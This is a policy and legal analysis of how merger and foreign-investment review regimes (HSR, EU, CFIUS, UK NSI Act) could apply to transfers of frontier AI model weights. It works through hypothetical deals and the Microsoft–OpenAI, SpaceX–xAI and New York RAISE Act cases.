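# Pre-notification review for transfers of control over frontier AI models

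## How merger and foreign investment review work, and what model weights are

Merger control and foreign investment screening are branches of law under which a government examines a business deal before the parties complete it. Merger control deals with competition, because a company that buys its main rival may be able to raise prices. Foreign investment screening deals with national security, for instance when a company tied to a hostile state wants to buy a maker of military electronics. In both, the parties to certain deals must send the authority a filing, called a notification, and then wait a set time before completing the deal while officials decide whether to object.

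Governments could apply the same procedure to frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Several laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. The companies that build these models get bought, license their technology, take on large investors and sometimes run out of money. Any of these events can lead to a transfer of control, in which a new person gains the power to run, copy, modify or direct the model. Legislators wrote the existing review laws mostly for companies, shares and physical assets, so the laws are a poor fit for a frontier model, whose most valuable part is a set of files.

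### Model weights

A language model turns input text into output text through a very long calculation. Engineers choose the form of the calculation in advance, such as how many layers it has and how each layer feeds the next. The model weights are the numbers by which the calculation multiplies its inputs at each step, and training sets their values. They start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money. The resulting weights contain what the model has learned and determine what it outputs.

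A weight usually takes up one or two bytes of storage. The largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, or about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Leading developers mostly keep the sizes of their newer models secret, but a hypothetical model with one trillion weights would take up two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, which is common in data centers, would take about 27 minutes. Engineers can round the weights to fewer digits, which shrinks the files to half their size or less, often with little loss of quality.

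A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and making one takes nothing away from the previous holder. Unlike someone who sells a factory, someone who sells a copy of the weights may still have the model, and so may anyone the buyer later gives the files to. In early 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model. About a week later, someone posted them on a public file-sharing network, and copies stayed in circulation despite Meta's takedown requests.

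Using the files requires a few other things, of which computing power is the most expensive. To run at a reasonable speed, a model has to fit in the memory of specialized chips, and a modern AI chip holds about 80 to 200 gigabytes. The two-terabyte model therefore needs 10 to 25 chips even to serve one user. Buying that many is a small expense for a company or a government, though a serious one for an individual, and anyone can rent the same chips by the hour. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips.

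The holder also needs code that describes the model's structure, converts text into the numbers the model works on, and spreads the calculation across many chips. Free software does all of this for published models. For a secret model with an unusual design, the holder needs the developer's own code or engineers who can reconstruct it.

Staff who know the model can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new data. Fine-tuning changes the model's behavior and can remove its safety restrictions at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A buyer that gets only the weights has the current model and a good starting point, but one that also gets the original team and its training code can build the model's successor.

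Most users of frontier models do not have the weights. They send text to the developer's servers, where the weights are stored, and get text back. The developer can cut off these customers' access, but it cannot stop someone who has the weight files and the chips to run them from using the model.

### Why review moved to before the closing

The United States has prohibited anticompetitive mergers since the Clayton Act of 1914, but for six decades no general rule required companies to notify the government before merging. The antitrust agencies often learned of a deal too late to stop it and had to sue after it closed. By the time a court ruled, the buyer had usually combined the two workforces, closed plants and mixed the companies' assets. Even when the agencies won, judges struggled to re-create a separate competitor, a task antitrust lawyers call "unscrambling the eggs."

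Undoing a completed merger could take many years. El Paso Natural Gas bought a potential competitor, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, in 1957, and the Justice Department sued the same year. In 1964 the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give the company up, but El Paso didn't finish doing so until 1974.

Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act in September 1976. The Act kept the legal test for an unlawful merger but required buyers and sellers in large deals to file with the antitrust agencies and wait before closing. This gave the agencies time to review the filings and, if necessary, go to court while the companies were still separate. Undoing a completed deal is difficult, and more so when the deal transfers model weights. A court can see whether a company has sold a pipeline as ordered, but if it orders a company to delete a file, it is harder to confirm that no copy survives anywhere.

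### From trigger to decision

The event that makes a deal reviewable is called a trigger. Under the EU Merger Regulation, the trigger is a lasting change of control over a business, if the companies' turnover is high enough. Under the HSR Act, it is an acquisition of voting shares or assets above a set value, which is $133.9 million in 2026. The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* covers companies and, separately, assets. A person gains control of an asset under the Act by acquiring a right or interest that allows them to use it, or direct its use, to a greater extent than before. The Act's examples of assets include source code, algorithms and software, but not weights. Weights very likely qualify anyway, because the list is only illustrative and the general category is information of economic value.

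In the United States, the next step is usually for both sides to file forms with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. Only one of the two agencies then takes the case, according to the FTC's outline of the process. The HSR Act, as published on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, limits the form to material that helps the agencies determine whether the deal may violate the antitrust laws. The FTC introduced a much longer form in February 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later for exceeding the agency's authority. Filers have been back on the old form since 19 March 2026, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). An American reviewer who wanted the first filing to include a model's safety tests, or the buyer's plans for guarding the weights, would almost certainly need a new statute.

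The filing starts the waiting period, during which the parties may not carry out any part of the deal. This is the standstill duty, and breaking it or failing to file is called gun-jumping. The American rule is strict. According to Chambers, companies cannot avoid it by closing most of the deal and keeping the part that worries the agencies separate. The European Commission, which enforces the EU Merger Regulation, is more flexible and can release parties from the standstill duty on request, after weighing the harm that the delay does to them or to others against the threat to competition. A developer about to miss payroll, for example, would have reason to request a release.

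Most reviews end in the first phase, including more than 90% of those in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Mergers procedures*. The rest go on to an in-depth inquiry. In the United States, this begins when the agency sends each party a "second request" for more documents and data before the first waiting period ends. The request typically covers internal business papers and information about products, market conditions and the likely effects of the merger. The agency may also question employees under oath. The parties cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied with the request and a further waiting period, normally 30 days, has passed.

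The HSR Act sets no deadline for complying with a second request, so the length of an in-depth review depends heavily on how fast the companies produce the documents. The Applied Antitrust course notes (2025) allow "multiple months" for it. In July 2026 the Justice Department returned to an older practice of targeted second requests, in which the parties agree to a timetable and first hand over the documents most likely to settle the matter. If those resolve the concern, the department can close the case without seeing the rest.

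At the end of a review, the authority can let the deal through, let it through on conditions, or try to stop it. To stop a deal, the American antitrust agencies have to persuade a federal judge. The FTC used to ask a court for a temporary block while it argued the merits before its in-house tribunal. It now seeks permanent injunctions directly from federal courts, according to the law firm Cooley's *FTC Court Win Blocks Henkel's Acquisition of Liquid Nails* (2026). The European Commission can prohibit a merger by its own decision, which the companies may then challenge in the EU courts, and in the UK a minister decides.

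The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign investment deals. It can impose conditions on a deal, known as a mitigation agreement, but only the President can prohibit one.

The regimes also differ in what happens if the authority does nothing. Under the HSR Act, the waiting period expires and the parties may close without formal approval. In the EU, a missed deadline counts as clearance. Under the UK Act, the minister has to approve any deal that requires a filing, and a deal completed without approval is void. This difference seldom matters much for ordinary mergers, but it would for a frontier model, because under the US and EU rules the weights could be transferred if an overstretched reviewer did not act in time.

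### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Clock | Legal test | If the parties do not file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSR Act (US) | Acquisition of voting shares or assets above a set value | 30 days (15 for cash tender offers); after a second request, normally 30 more days (10 for cash tender offers) from compliance | Whether the deal may substantially lessen competition | Civil penalties for each day of breach; the agencies can also sue to undo the deal |
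| EU Merger Regulation | Lasting change of control over a business, with turnover above set levels | 25 working days (35 if the parties offer remedies or a member state asks for the case), then 90 (up to 125 with extensions) | Whether the deal would significantly impede effective competition | Fines; the deal's validity depends on later clearance, and the Commission can order the parties to dissolve a merger it finds incompatible |
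| CFIUS (US) | Foreign control of a US business; some smaller foreign stakes in sensitive businesses; some real estate | Short form: 30 days. Full notice: 45 days, then 45 more (plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances), then 15 for the President | Whether the deal threatens to impair national security | Penalties where filing is mandatory; any unfiled deal stays open to review indefinitely |
| National Security and Investment Act (UK) | Control of a company or other entity, or of an asset | 30 working days from acceptance of the filing; after a call-in, 30 more, then 45 more, then any period the parties agree to | Whether the deal gives rise to a risk to national security | Void where filing is mandatory; other deals stay open to call-in for up to five years |

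In the UK, the minister first has 30 working days to decide whether to call a deal in for closer review. If the minister does so, a second period begins under section 23 of the Act, and only this one can be extended. People often combine the two periods and describe the UK timetable as 30 working days, extendable.

The figures are also hard to compare directly because the EU and the UK count working days, while the American regimes count calendar days. Leaving holidays aside, the two EU phases total 23 weeks without extensions, and the UK's two review periods total 21 weeks before any agreed extra time. A full CFIUS case that goes to the President nominally takes 15 weeks.

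The whole process takes longer than the official review period, partly because the clock starts only once the authority considers the filing complete. In the EU, the first phase has a fixed length however difficult the case is, so the Commission does much of its work in talks before the formal notification, according to the EU chapter of the Chambers guide. British officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a filing in the year to March 2026, up from four in 2022/23, according to *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) by the law firm Goodwin. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) advises clients to add three and a half to five months to a deal for a full CFIUS notice, including two to four weeks to prepare the papers.

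Review deadlines can also be paused or restarted. The Commission can suspend the EU deadline when it issues a formal decision demanding information that a company has failed to supply. CFIUS cannot extend an investigation beyond the extra 15 days, so parties still negotiating conditions near the deadline withdraw their notice and refile it, which restarts the count. Since 2022, almost a quarter of notices have run past 90 days and been withdrawn and refiled, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026). The firm adds that lapses in government funding, which totaled about four months across 2025 and 2026, paused the timetable of many deals filed in 2025.

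### Mandatory filing, voluntary filing and the call-in power

The HSR Act and the EU Merger Regulation require a filing for every deal above their thresholds, unless an exemption applies. Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals it can review. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) gives two main exceptions: deals in which a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in a sensitive US business, and deals involving businesses that make or design critical technologies subject to export controls.

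Foreign buyers file anyway because a deal that CFIUS has cleared is largely safe from later interference, while CFIUS can open a review of an unfiled deal on its own initiative at any time. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment, in 2020. President Trump ordered Suirui to sell it in 2025, and the Justice Department has since gone to court to enforce the order, according to Kirkland & Ellis. HSR clearance gives much weaker protection. Companies may close their deal after the 30-day waiting period, but under the statute on govinfo, the government's failure to act during that period does not bar a later challenge.

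The UK system combines the two approaches. Filing is mandatory for acquisitions of companies active in 17 sensitive areas of the economy (UK government, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, 2026). Artificial intelligence is one of them, though in March 2026 the government announced that it would exclude businesses that only use off-the-shelf AI tools. Filing is voluntary for other deals, but the minister can still review them using the call-in power. The minister must use this power within six months of learning about the deal and within five years of the deal itself. The five-year limit does not apply if the parties skipped a mandatory filing.

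Mandatory filing in the UK currently applies to purchases of companies, not assets. A buyer who takes over a British AI developer must therefore file and wait, but one who buys a copy of the developer's weights can proceed without filing, although the minister may still call the deal in. Ministers could close this gap without a new act of Parliament, because the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* already allows them to extend mandatory filing to specified assets by regulation.

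### Competition tests and security tests

A competition reviewer examines who sells competing products, how easily customers could switch, whether new firms could enter the market, and how the merger would affect prices and quality. The evidence is mostly economic, and companies can contest it in court. The buyer's identity matters mainly because of what else the buyer sells.

A security review focuses first on the buyer's identity and intentions. According to the Congressional Research Service, CFIUS combines the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the target, and the consequences for national security if the buyer exploits that vulnerability. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat. To block a deal, the President needs credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens to impair national security, and must also find that no other law deals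 with the danger adequately. The judgment about the buyer is a forecast of its conduct, much of it based on secret material, and outsiders see little of the reasoning. Goodwin describes the British process as a "black box" for similar reasons.

CFIUS applies its security test only to foreign buyers, while the British minister can apply the UK test to anyone. Investors linked to the UK were involved in 52% of the deals called in during 2025/26, more than investors linked to any other country.

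Suppose an American investment firm with no other AI business buys an American developer of a frontier model and plans to save money by dismissing the team that protects the weights from theft. The FTC would find no competing products and probably nothing to object to. The European Commission would probably find the same, if the companies' turnover were high enough for it to review the deal at all. CFIUS would have no foreign buyer to examine. Of the four authorities, only the British minister would have a plausible way to address the security problem. The minister could call the deal in if the developer had customers in the UK and the loss of the security team looked like a risk to British national security.

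## What counts as a transfer of control over a model

An investment firm that buys a whole developer acquires its shares and appoints its board, which company lawyers would recognize as a change of control. But a developer can also pass its model to someone else by licensing a copy of the weights, storing them on an investor's servers or publishing them, without any change in its own shareholders or directors. A review law for frontier models therefore has to specify what must change, and for whom, before a deal counts. Legal definitions of control over companies are the obvious place to start, but they cover only some of these cases.

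### Control over a company

According to Chambers, under the HSR Act's numerical test, a person controls a corporation by holding at least 50% of its voting securities or by having a present contractual power to name at least half of its directors. A person controls a partnership or limited liability company by having a right to at least half of its profits, or to at least half of its assets if it dissolves. More than one person can control the same entity. In an example from the FTC's rule, two companies each own 50% of a third, and both count as its ultimate parents.

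Under the HSR Act, control mainly determines who counts as one person. The agencies follow the chain of ownership up to an owner that nobody else controls, the "ultimate parent entity," and treat it and everything below it as one person. Moving shares or assets within that person generally requires no filing. Buying voting shares from a different person can require a filing even if the buyer ends up with only a few percent, provided the shares are worth enough and no exemption applies.

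According to Competition Policy International, control under EU law is the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business, whether through shares, assets, contracts or any other means, and no minimum shareholding applies. A minority shareholder that can veto the budget or the choice of senior managers will often have control.

The UK sets a lower threshold for control. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers on competition grounds, separately from the minister who handles national security. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes three levels of control. The lowest is material influence over a company's policy, which covers its strategic direction and market behavior. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is legal control through a controlling interest. Moving up a level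 counts as a new event, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains, so the CMA can review an investor again as its influence over a company grows.

CFIUS uses the broadest definition of control. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control*, in the eCFR, defines it as the power, exercised or not, to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting an entity. That power can come from a dominant minority of the votes, a board seat, a contract or an informal arrangement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 800.204 Control*, the same rule under an older number, begins its list of important matters with the sale, lease, pledge or other transfer of a company's principal assets, tangible or intangible. A foreign investor who can decide whether an AI company licenses out its weights would therefore very likely control the company under this definition. The Treasury Department's rules also cover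 some foreign investments that don't give the investor control but do provide access to certain information, certain rights or a role in substantive decisions.

### Control over a model

All of these tests measure power over an organization. Power over a model is a different thing, and it breaks down into four parts:

- the power to run it, which means getting outputs without depending on the previous holder's servers or consent;
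- the power to copy it, which means making another complete set of the weights;
- the power to modify it, usually by fine-tuning;
- the power to decide who may use it, and on what terms.

Different people can hold different powers over the same model. A backup company that stores a model's encrypted files can copy them but not run the model. A developer's directors decide who may use the model, though few of them could run it. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, so those customers can change how their version behaves without receiving the files.

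A contract can separate powers over a model that can't be separated in practice. A license may allow a company to run the weights but not to copy or fine-tune them. Once the company's engineers have readable files and enough chips, however, only the contract prevents them from copying or fine-tuning the model. The developer can sue over a breach but probably can't get every copy back. A definition meant for review before closing should therefore depend mainly on what the recipient will be able to do. Legal rights matter on their own only when someone buys the exclusive rights to a model, because even without the files, the buyer can go to court to stop others from using it.

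Company law can track control because shares are scarce. A buyer who acquires 60% of the votes leaves 40% for everyone else. But someone who sells a model's weights can keep a copy, so a rule triggered by a change of owner may miss the transfer.

An early print of New York's RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, placed safety duties on the "large developer" of a frontier model. The duties passed to a buyer only if the seller transferred its full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and kept none of them. A seller that kept even a narrow right to use the model would have remained the responsible developer, with no practical means of supervising the buyer's copy. The enacted law refers to "ownership of the frontier model," which leaves open a similar question about sellers that keep some rights.

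The UK's National Security and Investment Act comes closest to a workable test, because anyone who gains greater use of an asset counts as gaining control of it, even if the seller loses nothing. Read literally, though, the test might also cover an ordinary business customer who pays to send questions to a model on the developer's servers.

A narrower version avoids that result. A transaction transfers control when it gives a new person any of the four powers in a form the previous holder cannot withdraw at will, even if the previous holder keeps that power too. The developer can end an ordinary customer's access at will, so the customer has acquired no control.

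### Six test transactions

Suppose an American corporation has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations, three times the threshold in several laws. The table lists six things the corporation could do with the model and the powers a new person would gain from each.

| Transaction | Run | Copy | Modify | Decide who may use it | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sale of all its shares for $20 billion | Yes, through the company | Yes, through the company | Yes, through the company | Yes, through the company | Everything, under a new owner |
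| (b) Sale of the weights alone for $90 million in bankruptcy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, if it deletes its copies |
| (c) $2 billion nonexclusive license with a full copy, plus 60 staff hired | Yes | Yes, in practice | Yes, with expert help | Yes, in practice, for its own copy | All four powers, with fewer staff |
| (d) 49% nonvoting stake with an exclusive computing contract | No, but the investor can restrict running | Only if the investor can read the files | No | Partly, through pressure | All four powers, but it depends on the investor |
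| (e) Move of the weights to its own foreign subsidiary | Yes, for the subsidiary | Yes, for the subsidiary | Yes, for the subsidiary | No, the parent still decides | All four powers |
| (f) Public release of the weights | Yes, for anyone with enough chips | Yes, for anyone | Yes, for anyone with the skill and chips | Yes, each holder for its own copy | All but the ability to exclude others |

Only sale (a) would clearly require an HSR filing today. Its $20 billion value is far above $535.5 million, the threshold beyond which, according to Chambers, the size of the parties no longer matters. Yet the sale may change only who can give the engineers orders, while they keep running the same weights in the same building.

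In sale (b), the weights do move, and the price is below the $133.9 million filing threshold. The parties would also have to check the model's fair market value, because the HSR Act values assets at the higher of that and the price. A model that cost far more to train might be worth more than a distressed seller got for it, although a bidder who won an open auction at $90 million would have a good argument that $90 million was the market value. The condition in the table's "nothing, if it deletes its copies" also takes some work to meet, because a bankrupt company may have backups and test copies in several places and few employees left who know where they are.

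The buyer in (c) gets nearly everything the buyer in (a) does, and the 60 staff give it a realistic chance of building the next model as well. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) places many such license-and-hire deals, as now structured, outside the HSR Act, but notes that the law is unsettled. The deal in (c) is clearly a transfer under the four-power definition, because a new person can run, copy and modify the model and the developer cannot take the files back.

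Stake (d) is the hardest to place. Nonvoting shares don't count toward the HSR Act's 50% of votes, though converting them into voting shares later could require a filing. The computing contract matters more, because a developer that can buy computing from only one supplier has to keep that supplier content, and the supplier may also have the weights on its machines. But the power to slow or stop a model is different from the power to run it, so (d) on its own transfers none of the four powers completely. A foreign investor in this position might still come under CFIUS's broad definition. The CMA considered a similar case in its decision on Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI, which the law firm Weil discusses. It found no material influence but set out how a supply contract could create it. The CMA looks at whether computing commitments, distribution agreements or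 the prospect of future collaboration leave the developer so reliant on its partner that the partner can influence its commercial policy.

Move (e) generally needs no HSR filing because the ultimate parent stays the same. But it gives a new group of employees access to the weights, in a country whose courts and security services may be able to compel them to hand over the files. The definition covers the move if it treats the subsidiary as a new person and excludes it if it treats the whole corporate group as one person. Competition law has good reason to treat the group as one person, because a company doesn't compete with its own subsidiary. However, the location and the staff affect the security of the weights even when the ultimate parent stays the same.

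Release (f) gives the most power to the most people, and it has no buyer. Merger and investment laws are designed for an acquirer who can file, wait and accept conditions, so they don't suit release. The early New York print instead defined deployment to include making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, and required a written safety protocol beforehand. For release, that is probably a better approach than deal review. Deal review alone would give developers an incentive to release weights publicly, because they could do so immediately but would have to wait before transferring them to a single careful buyer.

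### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft combines features of (c) and (d). Microsoft first invested in 2019 and had put in over $13 billion by early 2025, according to the CMA. It had no right to appoint a director, but it had an exclusive license to most of OpenAI's intellectual property and had long been OpenAI's only supplier of computing. The contract also required OpenAI to host all its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

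The CMA became interested after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and it then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, most of whom were threatening to resign. OpenAI reinstated him on 21 November. If Microsoft had brought about his return, its influence might have grown into de facto control, which the CMA could have reviewed as a new event. The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December.

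The CMA took almost 15 months to decide whether it had jurisdiction. On 5 March 2025 it found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control its policy. Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI's own staff and executives had organized the petition for his return. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events. OpenAI had since raised $6.6 billion in a round that included several outside investors. In January 2025 it had also gained more freedom to buy computing elsewhere, which the CMA gave particular weight. Because the level of control had not changed, the CMA had no power to review the partnership and did not have to decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

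Microsoft had acquired its material influence in 2019, too long ago for the CMA to act on it. At the time, CMA staff had seen no reason to investigate a company that was not yet selling any products in the UK. The same could easily happen with other developers if an investor obtains long-term rights while a laboratory is small and the models that make those rights valuable arrive after the deadline for review.

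Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI would also have been hard to classify under American filing rules. OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited liability company when Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023, and according to Chambers, stakes in such companies are reportable only if they confer control. Whether the investment was reportable would have depended on whether it gave Microsoft a right to half of the profits or assets.

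The CMA studied the license as one possible source of influence over OpenAI's decisions. The terms of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring affect what Microsoft itself can do with the models, which is a separate matter. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would hold about 27% of the new company and that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032, including rights to models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is broadly as capable as people. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and to models meant only for research or internal use, end by 2030 at the latest. The agreement does not class model weights, architecture, inference code (the software that runs a model) or fine-tuning code as research, and Microsoft keeps its rights to them.

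Judged by the four powers, Microsoft has a great deal of control for a 27% shareholder. Its rights to the weights and inference code allow it to run the models, and the fine-tuning code helps it modify them. The agreement also limits how much computing Microsoft may use if it develops AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declares that AGI has been reached, which implies that Microsoft can build on the models. The announcement sets out no limits on copying, though a company has to copy a model to serve it from many data centers.

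The two companies amended their agreement again in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), the license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now serve its products on any cloud. Microsoft thus gave up much of its say over who else could offer the models but can still use them itself. According to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*, chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that Microsoft planned to "fully exploit" the new deal.

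A competition authority would probably welcome the amendment, but someone responsible for securing the weights might be less pleased, because using more clouds can mean that more companies store them on their machines. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI had already agreed to use Google's cloud in 2025 and had made Amazon the exclusive outside cloud distributor of its agent platform in February 2026.

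### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal as Musk looks to unify AI* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and that xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. The companies used a triangular merger, in which the buyer typically merges a new subsidiary with the target. The Star's *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) reported that xAI would survive as a wholly owned subsidiary and keep its debts and contracts separate from SpaceX's.

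Elon Musk was on both sides of the merger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, confirms that the merger took effect on 2 February and describes it as "between entities under common control." According to The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), Musk had about 79% of SpaceX's votes and about 42% of its equity in April, and the company expected him to have about 82.4% of the votes after the offering.

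The merger of SpaceX and xAI was probably exempt from HSR filing. Companies under the same ultimate parent can merge without filing, and Patel (2026), in a legal commentary, suggests that the two companies may have relied on this "intraperson" exemption. It would apply if Musk passed the 50% test at both companies. He clearly did at SpaceX, but the evidence for xAI is the phrase "common control," which comes from accounting rules that do not exactly match the HSR test.

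It is unconfirmed whether the companies relied on the exemption. Gibson Dunn (2026) lists antitrust lawyers in Washington, Brussels and London who worked on the deal, so someone checked the merger rules, but it does not give their conclusion. The merger's absence from the FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) proves little, because the list covers March, a month after the deal closed, and includes only filings for which the agencies shortened the waiting period.

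In the same list, the agencies named Musk personally as the other party when Tesla and several investment funds acquired stakes in March. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) identifies Tesla's purchase as the conversion of its xAI investment into a small stake in SpaceX. Tesla therefore had to notify the government of a minority holding, while the takeover of a frontier developer may have gone through without a filing.

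For competition law this makes some sense. Musk could direct both companies before and after the merger, so no independent rival disappeared. He also gained no new power under the four-power definition. But SpaceX's directors and executives gained a say over Grok, and if SpaceX later merges the two companies' engineering teams or data centers, new people will gain access to the weights. A model law could keep the exemption for deals within one ownership group as long as the people and places with access to the weights stay the same. A triangular merger might well qualify for the exemption on the day it closed, but the companies would have to give notice of the later integration, and of move (e).

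### Distillation, hosted access, cloud custody and theft

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A company sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the company can also see the probability that the original assigned to each possible next word, its model learns more from each example. This produces a new set of weights, often much smaller, that can reproduce a good part of the original's ability.

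The early version of the New York bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however much computing the distillation used. But its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, so a newcomer that distilled a model cheaply would have been exempt.

Distillation gives nobody any power over the original model. The company doing it creates a new model, over which it holds all four powers, and usually has no agreement with the original developer that anyone could review. Distillation could be treated as a transfer on the grounds that the capability matters more than the particular file, but this would make every large customer a possible recipient, because anyone who can collect enough of a model's answers can try to distill the model.

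A narrower rule is more practical. Developers often forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. A contract that lifts this ban, or sells outputs in bulk for such training, has two identifiable parties. Review could cover these contracts if the new model is likely to be nearly as capable as the original. The parties would have to predict the new model's capability before training, which is difficult, and disputes over the prediction would be common.

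Hosted access normally falls outside the definition because the developer can end it, although export law may treat it differently. Some contracts are harder to classify. If a government pays for a dedicated installation of a model in its own data center, and the developer cannot switch it off remotely, the government can run the model on its own terms even if the contract calls the arrangement a service. Exclusive access is also a hard case, because a company with the sole right to offer a model to others takes over part of the power to decide who may use it, even without the files.

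Cloud providers store model weights but usually have no right to use them. Their customers can encrypt stored weights and keep the keys, but the chips need the weights in readable form while they calculate. Some newer chips can hide data in use from the machine's operator, which makes copying the weights harder but not impossible. If every hosting contract counted as a transfer, developers would have to notify each new data center, and reviewers would spend much of their time on routine computing purchases. Excluding all hosting contracts would let a buyer avoid review by describing its purchase as hosting. A hosting contract should therefore count as a transfer if the provider can read the weights or is allowed to run the model for its own purposes. Microsoft has a license as well as hosting contracts, so its arrangement would count.

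A thief who obtains readable weights can run, copy and modify the model as well as any buyer could. But theft is not a useful trigger for review, because a thief will not file a notification and wait 30 days. The early print of the New York bill treated the theft of weights as a safety incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The developer then had 72 hours to report it to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways.

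## Notice, waiting period or later unwinding

The parties to a deal know about the transfer weeks or months ahead, so a legislature can ask more of them than of a developer whose weights are stolen, which can report the theft only afterward. The weakest duty is notice alone, under which the parties tell an authority about the transfer and may carry it out at once. A stronger rule adds a waiting period, as the HSR Act does. Prior approval, which the UK requires for mandatory filings, is stronger still because the parties need an official's consent. A legislature can instead let officials review a deal after it closes and order the parties to undo it, as CFIUS does with some deals that nobody filed.

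New York has enacted a notice rule for frontier models, and a bill in Congress contains a similar one. Neither would give an official time to stop a transfer.

### Notice in New York

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, is part of the RAISE Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model passes to someone else or the reported information changes materially.

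The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, three contacts and owners. A privately held developer lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. Beneficial owners are those who enjoy the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. A shareholder with 27%, the stake Microsoft has in OpenAI, therefore appears only if the developer is privately held.

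This information tells an official whom to call but is not much use for judging a transfer. The law does not require disclosure of what rights the buyer of a model is getting, where the weights will go or how the buyer will protect them. The duty to renew arises "whenever" ownership changes, which leaves unclear whether the developer has to renew before the transfer or may do so afterward. The office cannot refuse a renewal on the grounds that it distrusts the buyer, and the penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day, which would be negligible for a company paying billions for a model.

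The duty also stays with the company that trained the model. The early print of the RAISE bill passed a seller's duties to some buyers, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repealed and replaced the original version, omits that clause. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to, so the seller still counts as one even if it no longer has the model. An investment firm that buys the weights but has never trained anything is not a frontier developer, however large it is. The firm owes New York no disclosure statement. It also doesn't need the published safety framework that a large developer must write and follow, which has to explain, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer.

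A buyer that fine-tunes the model is harder to classify. The original training run and any later fine-tuning both count toward the 10^26 threshold, so a small amount of extra training on a model already over the threshold might make the buyer a developer. But the definition of a developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use," which suggests that only the buyer's own training counts. The office could settle this by regulation.

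According to the New York State Senate, the early print also prohibited a developer from deploying a model, which included giving someone else a copy, if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A seller would have had to assess its buyer and could have been taken to court if its assessment was unreasonable. The replacement text omits this prohibition. It requires a public report on a new or substantially modified model at or before deployment, but the report describes the model rather than its recipients.

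### The FRONTIER Act bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would adopt much of New York's registration duty at the federal level. Large developers, which the bill defines by revenue and AI spending, would file their statements with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Section 4(k)(3) would require renewal every year, or "not later than the date of any transfer of ownership" of a frontier model if that comes first. This settles the timing that New York left vague, though a developer could still file and hand over the weights on the same day. The bill would require the same owner lists as New York and set a penalty of $10,000 a day.

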